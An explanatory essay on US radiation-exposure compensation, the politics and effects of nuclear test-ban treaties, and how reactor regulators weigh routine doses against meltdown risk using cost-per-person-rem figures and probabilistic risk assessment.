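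Claiming compensation is simpler than going to trial, but many claims are still rejected. Based on Congressional Research Service figures, officials had rejected about 41% of decided claims from test participants, 34% from uranium workers and 15% from downwinders by August 2026. Native News Online (2025) reports that old documents are particularly hard to find in remote Navajo communities, where medical records may be sparse. Native people had received over $370 million by July 2024, around 13% of all payments. But cancer treatment can cost more than $150,000, and some patients on the reservation drive three hours each way to get it. Billiman's daughter Maggie said her family wanted better health care more than money. Uranium workers get medical coverage and another $50,000 through a separate programme, but the coverage doesn't extend to children exposed through contact with them.

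Billiman died of stomach cancer, which is on the list of diseases for downwinders but not the one for miners. A family in this position has to base its claim on where the man lived, even if he worked in the mines for years.

### Who gets paid under different rules

The Act uses presumptive compensation, which pays anyone with a listed disease and a listed exposure, without requiring proof that the exposure caused the disease. The main alternative is to pay according to the probability of causation, the chance that radiation caused a particular person's cancer. Doctors usually can't tell a tumour caused by radiation from any other, so they estimate this chance from studies of groups of people.

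The calculation starts with excess relative risk (ERR), the increase in risk as a share of the ordinary risk. An ERR of 0.3 means that for every 100 cancers expected without radiation, the exposed group has 130. The extra 30 make up 23% of the total:

Probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR) = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23%

A claimant with this result gets nothing under a rule that requires at least 50%, but gets the full payment under a presumption.

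*Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners* (Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues, 2006) studied 59,001 men who worked for Wismut, an East German company that mined uranium for the Soviet Union. It estimated that each working level month of exposure raised the risk of lung cancer by 0.21%. At that average rate, a miner would need about 143 working level months to reach an ERR of 0.3, and 476 to reach the 50% threshold. The American law accepts miners with 40, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. These conversions are rough because the risk also varied with age and the time since exposure.

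Suppose 1,000 people have the disease and the full payment is $100,000. The table compares the two rules with a proportional rule, which pays each person the probability multiplied by $100,000.

| Rule | ERR of 0.3 (about 231 cancers due to radiation) | ERR of 1.5 (600 due to radiation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full at 50% or more | $0 | $100 million |
| Presumption | $100 million | $100 million |
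| Proportional payment | $23 million | $60 million |

With an ERR of 0.3, radiation caused the cancers of 231 out of every 1,000 exposed people with cancer, and under the 50% rule none of them is compensated. Each claimant has the same 23% chance that radiation caused their cancer, so a government could expose any number of people to a moderate risk and never pay. The presumption compensates all 231, but also the 769 people who would have become ill anyway. Proportional payment produces the right total, but each person whose cancer was caused by radiation receives less than a quarter of the full sum.

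Employers and unions in the British nuclear industry chose a version of the proportional rule. Their scheme pays a quarter of the full amount when the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer is 20% to 30%, and more in steps up to full payment at 50%. The United States requires a probability of at least 50% for many former workers at its weapons plants, but officials use the 99th percentile of the uncertainty range for each person's probability. A worker whose best estimate is 23% can therefore still qualify if the estimate is uncertain enough.

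The formula favours the government because it counts only additional cancers. If radiation gave someone a cancer at 50 that would otherwise have appeared at 70, the person lost 20 healthy years, but the formula may not count that cancer as caused by radiation. A probability rule also requires an estimate of each person's dose, which the agencies that ran the tests often did not measure. Missing records that the government should have kept therefore count against claimants.

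That seems to me the best argument for a presumption in these cases. It is stronger for miners, whose risk is well established, than for veterans. If we take the 14% leukaemia excess at face value, the average probability of causation is only about 12%. A presumption also helps veterans with listed cancers claim disability benefits, but Kiefer (2024) argued in *Time is running out to recognize, compensate aging atomic veterans* that those benefits come too slowly for many of them.

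However, a presumption needs a geographic boundary, and fallout crossed county lines. Congress left out New Mexico's downwinders for 35 years, although the first bomb exploded there. The city of Las Vegas is still outside the covered area. Under a probability rule, someone with a high dose could qualify wherever they were exposed.

### The lapse and revival of the law

The programme closed to new claims on 10 June 2024. The Senate had voted to expand it in 2023 and again in March 2024, but House Republican leaders would not hold a vote because of the cost (Kimball, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*, 2025). In 2023, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a wide expansion would cost $147.1 billion over ten years (Roll Call, *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people*, 2025).

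A narrower version became law on 4 July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Downwinders and test participants now receive $100,000, the same as miners. Congress added all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho to the downwind area and extended the eligible years for uranium work from 1971 to 1990. It also covered people with listed cancers who had lived, worked or studied for two years near certain sites in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska contaminated by waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. They receive at least $50,000. If they have died, their surviving families receive $25,000. None of the payments rises with inflation. Consumer prices have more than doubled since 1990, so a downwinder's $100,000 buys less than the original $50,000 did, and a miner's payment has lost over half its value.

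The Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 12/31/2025* (2025), *AWARDS TO DATE 04/20/2026* (2026) and November announcement (2026) show that claims have increased quickly.

| Date | Claims under the 2025 law | Approved | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,085 | 1,008 | $76 million |
| 20 April 2026 | 25,891 | 3,432 | $246 million |
| 17 November 2026 | over 67,000 | over 14,000 | over $1 billion |

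Officials had denied only one of these claims by April. The denial rate may rise, since officials may have approved the best-documented claims first, and most applicants were still waiting in November.

Kimball reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimated the 2025 law's total cost at $7.7 billion, while Roll Call says the office estimated $49.5 billion in budget authority by 2029. The payments so far fit the lower figure better. They average about $70,000, so approving all 67,000 claims would cost roughly $4.7 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* cites an estimate that the law newly covers 125,000 people. Paying each of them that average would cost nearly $9 billion.

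Under current law, people have until 31 December 2027 to file claims. A bill that James Moylan, Guam's delegate to the House, introduced on 17 August 2026 would extend the deadline to 2042 and raise payments to $150,000 (Obee, 2026, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*). It would also cover Guam, Montana, Colorado, the rest of Nevada and Arizona, and veterans who cleaned up radioactive debris in the Pacific. Claimants without official records could use sworn statements, which matters especially to tribal and rural communities, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026). Communities could petition to join the programme instead of needing a new act of Congress each time, according to Moylan's office's summary of the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass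 the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Marshall Islands

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. The largest, Bravo, yielded 15 megatons in 1954, about 200 times as much as the biggest open-air test in Nevada. Its fallout landed on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. The islanders had received high doses of radiation by the time American forces evacuated them about two days later, and many of the children went on to develop thyroid disease.

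In a settlement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided $150 million for a trust fund and the Marshall Islands gave up all further claims over the nuclear tests. A tribunal set up under the agreement also presumed that the tests had caused certain listed diseases, so islanders who had them could be paid without proving the cause. The tribunal eventually awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damage to land, but the fund ran out after paying only a small fraction of that.

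The 1990 Act expressly excludes the Marshallese claims covered by the settlement. An American soldier who served in the garrison on Enewetak, one of the atolls used for testing, can receive $100,000 for a listed cancer, but an islander with the same cancer cannot claim under the Act.

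## Did the campaign against nuclear fallout reduce the danger of nuclear war?

The Bravo test of March 1954 harmed Japanese fishermen as well as the people of Rongelap. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. White ash fell for hours on the *Lucky Dragon*, a tuna boat working outside the danger zone the United States had announced, and all 23 of the crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, though it is still disputed whether radiation or hepatitis from blood transfusions killed him. Inspectors then found radioactive tuna in Japanese ports. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

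Fallout was already in people's food, while nuclear war remained a tail risk they could only imagine. Campaigners hoped that anger over this chronic harm would force governments into an agreement that also made war less likely.

### Milk, teeth and a petition

A hydrogen bomb throws debris into the stratosphere, where winds carry it around the world before it comes down over months or years. The debris includes strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Like iodine-131, strontium-90 reaches children through milk, but it settles in their growing bones. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so storing the milk for a few weeks did not protect them.

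In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. A milk tooth takes up strontium as it forms, around the time of birth, so a tooth shed at seven is a record of fallout seven years earlier. The Baby Tooth Survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Its first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising through the early 1950s. Later tests found about 50 times as much in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950, but this finding came too late to influence the 1963 test ban treaty. The 1950 level was close to zero, and the survey measured exposure rather than illness.

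Scientists disagreed about how much the exposure mattered. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the American hydrogen bomb, compared the danger to each person to that of being an ounce overweight. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet one, calculated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually claim about 10,000 victims, mostly through radioactive carbon that lasts for thousands of years. At that rate, Bravo alone would claim 150,000 victims, but over 8,000 years that is fewer than 20 a year worldwide, too few for any health ministry to detect. If the linear no-threshold model holds at such low doses, Teller and Sakharov could both be roughly right, because a tiny risk to each person adds up to many deaths across billions of people.

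The American chemist Linus Pauling agreed with Sakharov about the total. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an end to nuclear tests. It warned of damage to health and to future generations, but also presented a test ban as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. Teller wanted testing to continue, partly to strengthen deterrence and partly to develop bombs that produced less fallout.

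### What the 1963 treaty banned

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

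The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963, avoided that dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border.

President Kennedy cited the danger of fallout to win public support for the treaty. He conceded that the number of children with cancer might seem "statistically small" compared with natural hazards, but said this was not a statistical issue. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Pauling and the peace groups with much of Kennedy's interest in a ban. But public pressure had been strong since 1957, and agreement came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, so the campaign does not explain the timing.

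### What happened to fallout, testing and arsenals

The table leaves out tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union carried out none and the United States carried out 47. The doses are world averages estimated by the UN's scientific committee on radiation.

| | Before or at the treaty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 300 (1945–1962) | 683 (1964–1992) |
| Soviet tests | 221 (1949–1962) | 494 (1964–1990) |
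| Yearly dose from fallout | 0.11 millisieverts (1963) | about 0.005 (2000) |
| American warheads | about 28,000 (1963) | about 31,000 (1967 peak) |
| Soviet warheads | about 4,000 (1963) | about 40,000 (1986 peak) |

The treaty worked as a public health measure. The radiation dose from fallout was already under 5% of the dose from natural sources in 1963, and it then fell by more than 90%. France and China did not sign, and they exploded more than 60 bombs in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, but these accounted for only about 30 of the 440 megatons from all countries' atmospheric explosions.

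Testing continued, mostly underground. Like the chimney filter in the coal example, the move underground left the larger danger in place. Both superpowers used underground tests to develop new warheads, including ones small enough for a single missile to carry several.

A bigger arsenal raises the number of people a war could kill, but it does not necessarily make war more likely, and some strategists think it deters attack. Researchers could track fallout by measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth, but they had no comparable record of the chance of war. That chance clearly did not disappear. In September 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 warheads between them, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles.

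### Did a partial ban delay a full one?

Critics of the treaty argue that once fallout declined, so did the public pressure that might have won a complete ban. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), cites polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% in 1964. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, also made their support for the treaty in the Senate conditional on the country keeping up a vigorous programme of underground tests.

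Events in Soviet Kazakhstan also fit this argument. In February 1989, radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for protests, and a mass movement formed within days. The authorities cancelled most of that year's planned tests, and the site closed in 1991. People had lived beside underground testing for 25 years, but large public protests began only when the tests noticeably polluted the air again.

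The polls are weaker evidence than they look. Boyer himself gives several reasons for the public's loss of interest, including the Vietnam War, which occupied many activists. Relief after the Cuban crisis probably also contributed. The argument also assumes that a full ban was achievable in 1963, which is doubtful. The governments had failed to agree on inspections even when public concern was highest, and a signed agreement would still have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. When the Senate voted on a full ban in 1999, it fell well short of two-thirds.

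Defenders of the 1963 treaty say it built the trust that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 possible. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Its preamble recalls the commitment in the 1963 treaty to seek an end to all tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped efforts to ban tests. When its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, they set 1996 as the deadline for completing a full test ban, and negotiators met it.

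That is good evidence that the treaties supported each other, but it does not show that the second depended on the first. The UN had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, before the partial ban existed. The main obstacle in the mid-1960s was an American plan to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies, and the superpowers settled the central terms soon after the United States dropped the plan. China's first test, in October 1964, had also given both superpowers a strong reason to stop other countries from developing their own weapons.

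If the fallout campaign did reduce the danger of war, it probably did so indirectly, by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The partial test ban contributed by making a first bomb harder to develop for any member unable to test underground, but its contribution may have been small. India had joined the treaty and still tested a bomb underground in 1974.

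### A campaign that put victims and war in one treaty

Later campaigners tried to address the two dangers together. From 2013, governments and non-profits held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, where survivors and doctors spoke alongside experts on accidental war. They argued that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion in a city. In October 2016 a UN committee voted to open negotiations on a ban. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) describes how activists divided the world's countries among themselves before the vote and lobbied the delegates one by one.

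The result was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017 and which took effect in 2021. It bans possessing, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, so a country could not comply just by moving its tests underground.

Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty concern people already harmed by nuclear weapons. Under Article 6, a member must provide affected people under its jurisdiction with medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and help with social and economic inclusion, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires members that are able to help to do so, and makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting affected members. But the countries that carried out the tests have not joined. The duties in Article 6 therefore fall on countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati,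 where foreign or former rulers exploded the bombs. Unlike the American compensation law, the treaty sets no payments and has no fund.

Seventy-five countries are full members and another 26 have signed but not yet ratified, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, but none has nuclear weapons. The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (川崎, 2026), a campaigner's newsletter, speakers on victim assistance included Aboriginal Australians, people from French Polynesia and a group that supports Japanese fishing crews exposed at Bikini.

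The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Governments agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), a report for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, adds that the mechanism will match affected countries with donors, while a special committee works out how a fund would be run and financed. The treaty's members next meet in November 2028.

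Progress on the fund has been slow. Officials leading the discussions surveyed governments and affected communities about it in April 2024 (United Nations, 2025). Atwood and Delaflora Cassol then studied four existing funds, including one for victims of human trafficking, and set out three options in *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW*. The committee has no money to distribute, which fits a warning the British think tank BASIC gave before the conference. In *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), it said that too much attention to procedure could delay real help.

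The treaty has had little visible effect on the danger of war. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, credits it with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing but says it has not put enough pressure on the nuclear-armed states. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the total is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Campaigners in the 1950s could frighten voters in the countries that were testing because the fallout was in those voters' milk. By contrast, much of the harm that Article 6 addresses happened decades ago, often to people far from the capitals where officials decide on nuclear weapons.

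### Testing policy in 2026

Negotiators completed a full ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996, but it is still not in force. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a fixed list ratify it. The nine holdouts include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most governments observe the ban anyway. The last confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017.

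In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and none had taken place by September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump had accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Washington specifically alleges that China set off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that monitoring stations recorded a seismic event on the day of the alleged test, but that the data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the test ban treaty were in force.

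This problem also kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, though it now concerns much smaller yields. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. American researchers recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). In October 2026 the United States and China were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

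## How do reactor regulators weigh small routine doses against a meltdown?

Regulators mostly handle routine doses by putting a price on them, and meltdowns by limiting how often they may happen. A working reactor gives its staff small doses of radiation every year, and its neighbours far smaller ones. It also has a small chance of overheating until its fuel melts, which could release more radioactivity in a few days than centuries of normal operation would. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the bomb tests, also licensed the first power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975.

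### The price of a small dose

American regulators measure radiation doses in rem (1 rem is 10 millisieverts), and the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows a worker up to 5 rem a year and a member of the public 0.1 rem. Below those limits it relies on the linear no-threshold model, and it estimates that each rem raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 0.058 percentage points. If that estimate is right, the limit alone protects workers rather weakly, because receiving 5 rem a year for ten years would raise a worker's chance of dying of cancer by almost 3 percentage points.

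Besides setting dose limits, NRC rules require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Plants must make every reasonable effort to stay as far below the limits as is practical, given the cost and the available technology.

To decide what is reasonable, an analyst can put a dollar value on the dose avoided. The unit is the person-rem, which is one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. (Under the linear model, both cause the same expected number of deaths.) In its 2022 report *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, the NRC multiplied the value of a statistical life by the risk per rem:

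$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220

It rounded this to $5,200, in 2014 dollars.

Suppose 20 workers each receive 0.3 rem a year while maintaining a set of pipes, and a lead shield would halve their dose. The shield would avert 3 person-rem a year, worth $15,600 at $5,200 per person-rem. Over 20 years that comes to $312,000, minus $26,000 for the 5 person-rem received by the people who install the shield. The net reduction in dose would prevent an expected 0.03 deaths. Discounting future savings lowers the shield's net value to about $206,000 at a 3% rate and $139,000 at 7%, so if it costs $200,000, the plant should buy it only at the lower rate.

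In 1975 the NRC found published estimates of the value of avoiding one person-rem that ranged from $10 to $980, with no agreement on which was right, so it adopted $1,000 "as an interim measure". That figure is still in the regulation on reactors' waste-treatment systems, although consumer prices have risen about sixfold. Once a plant's releases are very low, its operator can decline to install a filter that costs $1,500 per person-rem avoided, even though the NRC has since estimated the benefit at $5,200. Plants often spend far more than $5,200 per person-rem to protect their own workers, partly because a worker who reaches the annual dose limit can't work in radiation areas for the rest of that year.

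### Farmer's curve

Early reactor regulators chose a "maximum credible accident", usually a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required the plant to withstand it. They left anything worse out of the analysis, much as the climate economists Weitzman criticised left out improbable warming.

F. R. Farmer, a British safety official, argued in 1967 that no clear line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He plotted the frequency of radioactive releases against their size, both on logarithmic scales, and drew a sloping line across the graph. A design was acceptable if all its possible accidents fell below the line.

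The slope of the line determines how much extra weight a large accident gets. With a slope of −1, a release ten times as large has to be ten times as rare, so every point on the line has the same expected annual loss. Farmer chose a steeper slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. He in effect asked for more protection against one large release than against many small ones with the same total.

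### How to estimate something that has hardly ever happened

To use Farmer's graph, engineers needed frequencies for accidents that nobody had seen. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the NRC in 1975, estimated these frequencies using probabilistic risk assessment. The method estimates how often a system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts along each path to an accident.

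An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. For example, a simplified plant might lose outside electricity once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling system, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core, but it fails one time in ten.

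The fault tree for the diesels has an "and" gate at the top because both have to fail. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The event tree then has three paths.

| After outside power fails | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 = 0.04998 | Core safe |
| Both diesels fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 = 0.000018 | Core safe for now |
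| Both diesels fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 | Core damage |

This sequence damages the core once in 500,000 years. In a real assessment, analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to get the core-damage frequency, then use further trees to estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm.

The weak point is the assumption that the diesels fail independently. Bad fuel or one careless mechanic could disable both. If they always failed together, core damage would occur once in 10,000 years. The Reactor Safety Study often had little data on shared failures, so it took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which for this plant would be about once in 70,000 years. Critics considered this arbitrary, and later analysts have tried to estimate shared failures from operating records.

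The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a small leak made worse by human error. The study had identified small leaks and human error as larger risks than the big pipe break on which regulators had concentrated.

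Disagreements about the risk estimates persisted. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared published risk studies for near-identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, but the studies rated some events as 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Differences in equipment or local conditions might explain part of that gap, but probably not a factor of 20.

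The NRC nevertheless relies on probabilistic risk assessment more than ever. In March 2026 it finalised an optional licensing process that uses the method to evaluate new reactor types, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Some of those designs have no operating record.

### The 1986 safety goals

Regulators need a safety standard to judge whether an estimated accident frequency is acceptable. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island recommended that the NRC decide how safe is safe enough, according to Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. In 1986 the NRC set two numerical goals. An accident at a plant should not raise the average neighbour's risk of prompt death by more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The plant's operation should not raise cancer deaths in the area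 by more than 0.1% of cancer deaths from other causes. Many in the industry had wanted 1%.

With the death rates of the time, the goals come to roughly the following.

| | Yearly risk from other causes | Most the plant should add |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental death, within one mile | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer death, within ten miles | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |

If 100,000 people live within ten miles, about 200 of them die of cancer each year, and the plant is allowed to add one death every five years. NRC staff usually check simpler substitutes, which limit core damage to once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release to once in 100,000. A plant that only just meets the core-damage target satisfies the first goal if such an accident has less than a 1 in 200 chance of killing the average person within a mile. That chance depends on the containment building and on evacuation.

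The goals limit risk to the average individual near the plant, so they are the same whether a thousand or a million people live nearby. They also leave out contaminated land and lost homes. The Fukushima accident of 2011 forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes but caused no prompt radiation deaths, so its harm would not count under the first goal.

The policy statement is not a regulation, but it influences how the NRC decides whether to require improvements at existing plants. The NRC can order whatever it considers necessary for "adequate protection". Any other improvement must increase safety substantially and be worth its cost, so the price per person-rem also affects decisions about meltdowns. Suppose a third diesel generator would lower the chance of a large release by 1 in 100,000 a year, and the release would expose the surrounding population to a total of 5 million person-rem.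 The generator would avert an average of 50 person-rem a year, worth $260,000, plus whatever property damage it prevents.

This calculation treats 50 expected person-rem from a catastrophe the same as 50 from routine work, except that it sets a higher price where people would receive large doses quickly. Farmer's line would have given the catastrophe more weight. The NRC's 1983 trial version of the safety goals included a test of $1,000 per person-rem for improvements to reduce accident risk. The final version left it out after commenters disagreed about the figure, but analysts kept using it.

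### Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years

The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have badly damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At the target rate of one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, one would expect about two.

| Claimed rate of core damage | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
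|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Three accidents are therefore consistent with the target, but they would be surprising if the 1975 estimate applied to reactors worldwide, and very surprising if the rate were 1 in 100,000. This comparison is rough. Fukushima destroyed three cores, so counting cores instead of accidents gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including smaller fuel melts, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would raise the count further. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed, and designers of new reactors can reasonably argue that the old ones are a poor guide to theirs.

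The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also show that event and fault trees tended to leave out trained crews acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the reactor's state. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the operators had disabled safety systems for a test and withdrawn most of the control rods. Nobody had told them that, in that state, putting the rods back could briefly increase the power. It's much harder for an analyst to assign a probability to actions like these than to an operator forgetting a step.

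At Fukushima the earthquake cut off outside power and the diesels started as designed. Then a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was built to withstand flooded most of them, along with the switchboards. The owner's staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences. In the simplified plant above, a once-in-1,000-years flood that disabled the outside power, both diesels and the pump would raise the core-damage frequency from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and adding a third diesel in the same basement would hardly help.

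### Learning from near misses

Meltdowns are too rare to correct the estimates quickly, so regulators also study events that could have led to one. The NRC began calculating how close each serious incident came to core damage after the Lewis review recommended it. Analysts treat the failures that happened as certain in the event tree, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If the simplified plant lost outside power and one diesel did not start, core damage would follow only if the other diesel and the pump both failed. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500, and analysts would assign it to the incident even if nothing worse happened.

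Analysts can add up these chances over many incidents. Ten such events in 2,000 reactor-years amount to 0.02 expected meltdowns, or one per 100,000 reactor-years. The accuracy of the total is still limited by the accuracy of the trees, but it uses real failures, including combinations nobody had thought to put in the trees.

Incidents also change the estimated failure rates. Suppose the figure of 1 in 50 for the diesels came from two failures in 100 starts, and the next 100 starts produce five more. The combined rate is seven in 200, or 3.5%. The estimated chance of both diesels failing independently is the square of that rate, so it roughly triples.

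A warning helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, which had also built Three Mile Island's reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so when the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island 18 months later. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC estimated the chance that this would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

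### Who would pay

In the 1950s insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious reactor accident, and utilities would not build reactors without insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until 2065. Owners carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays a share, up to about $166 million per reactor in instalments. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed any money.

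People harmed by a serious accident, unlike the plaintiffs in *Allen v. United States*, would not have to prove negligence. They would still have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which for most cancers is harder than proving negligence. The American compensation pool was large enough for the country's one large accident, Three Mile Island, which cost insurers only about $71 million. But compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, about four times what the American pool could pay.

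Economists often describe the cap as a subsidy, though its size depends on the same uncertain frequencies. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, of which $84 billion is uncovered. If it happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the uninsured cost to the public averages $840,000 per reactor each year. If it happens once in 10,000, the average is $8.4 million. The cap leaves victims and taxpayers to bear the largest losses, but owners still have reasons for caution. A meltdown would also destroy a plant worth billions, and sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch one another.

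### The dispute over small doses

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. He argued in the order that they lack a "sound scientific basis" and make plants guard against radiation below natural levels, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA first, without a public rulemaking.

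The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also left the standard dose limits in place, but it would remove ALARA from its rules. Plants would have to take set steps as doses rise, such as training above about 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. They could decline further protection that costs too much, with a suggested threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. Workers could receive up to 10 rem in one year if their five-year average stayed within the limit.

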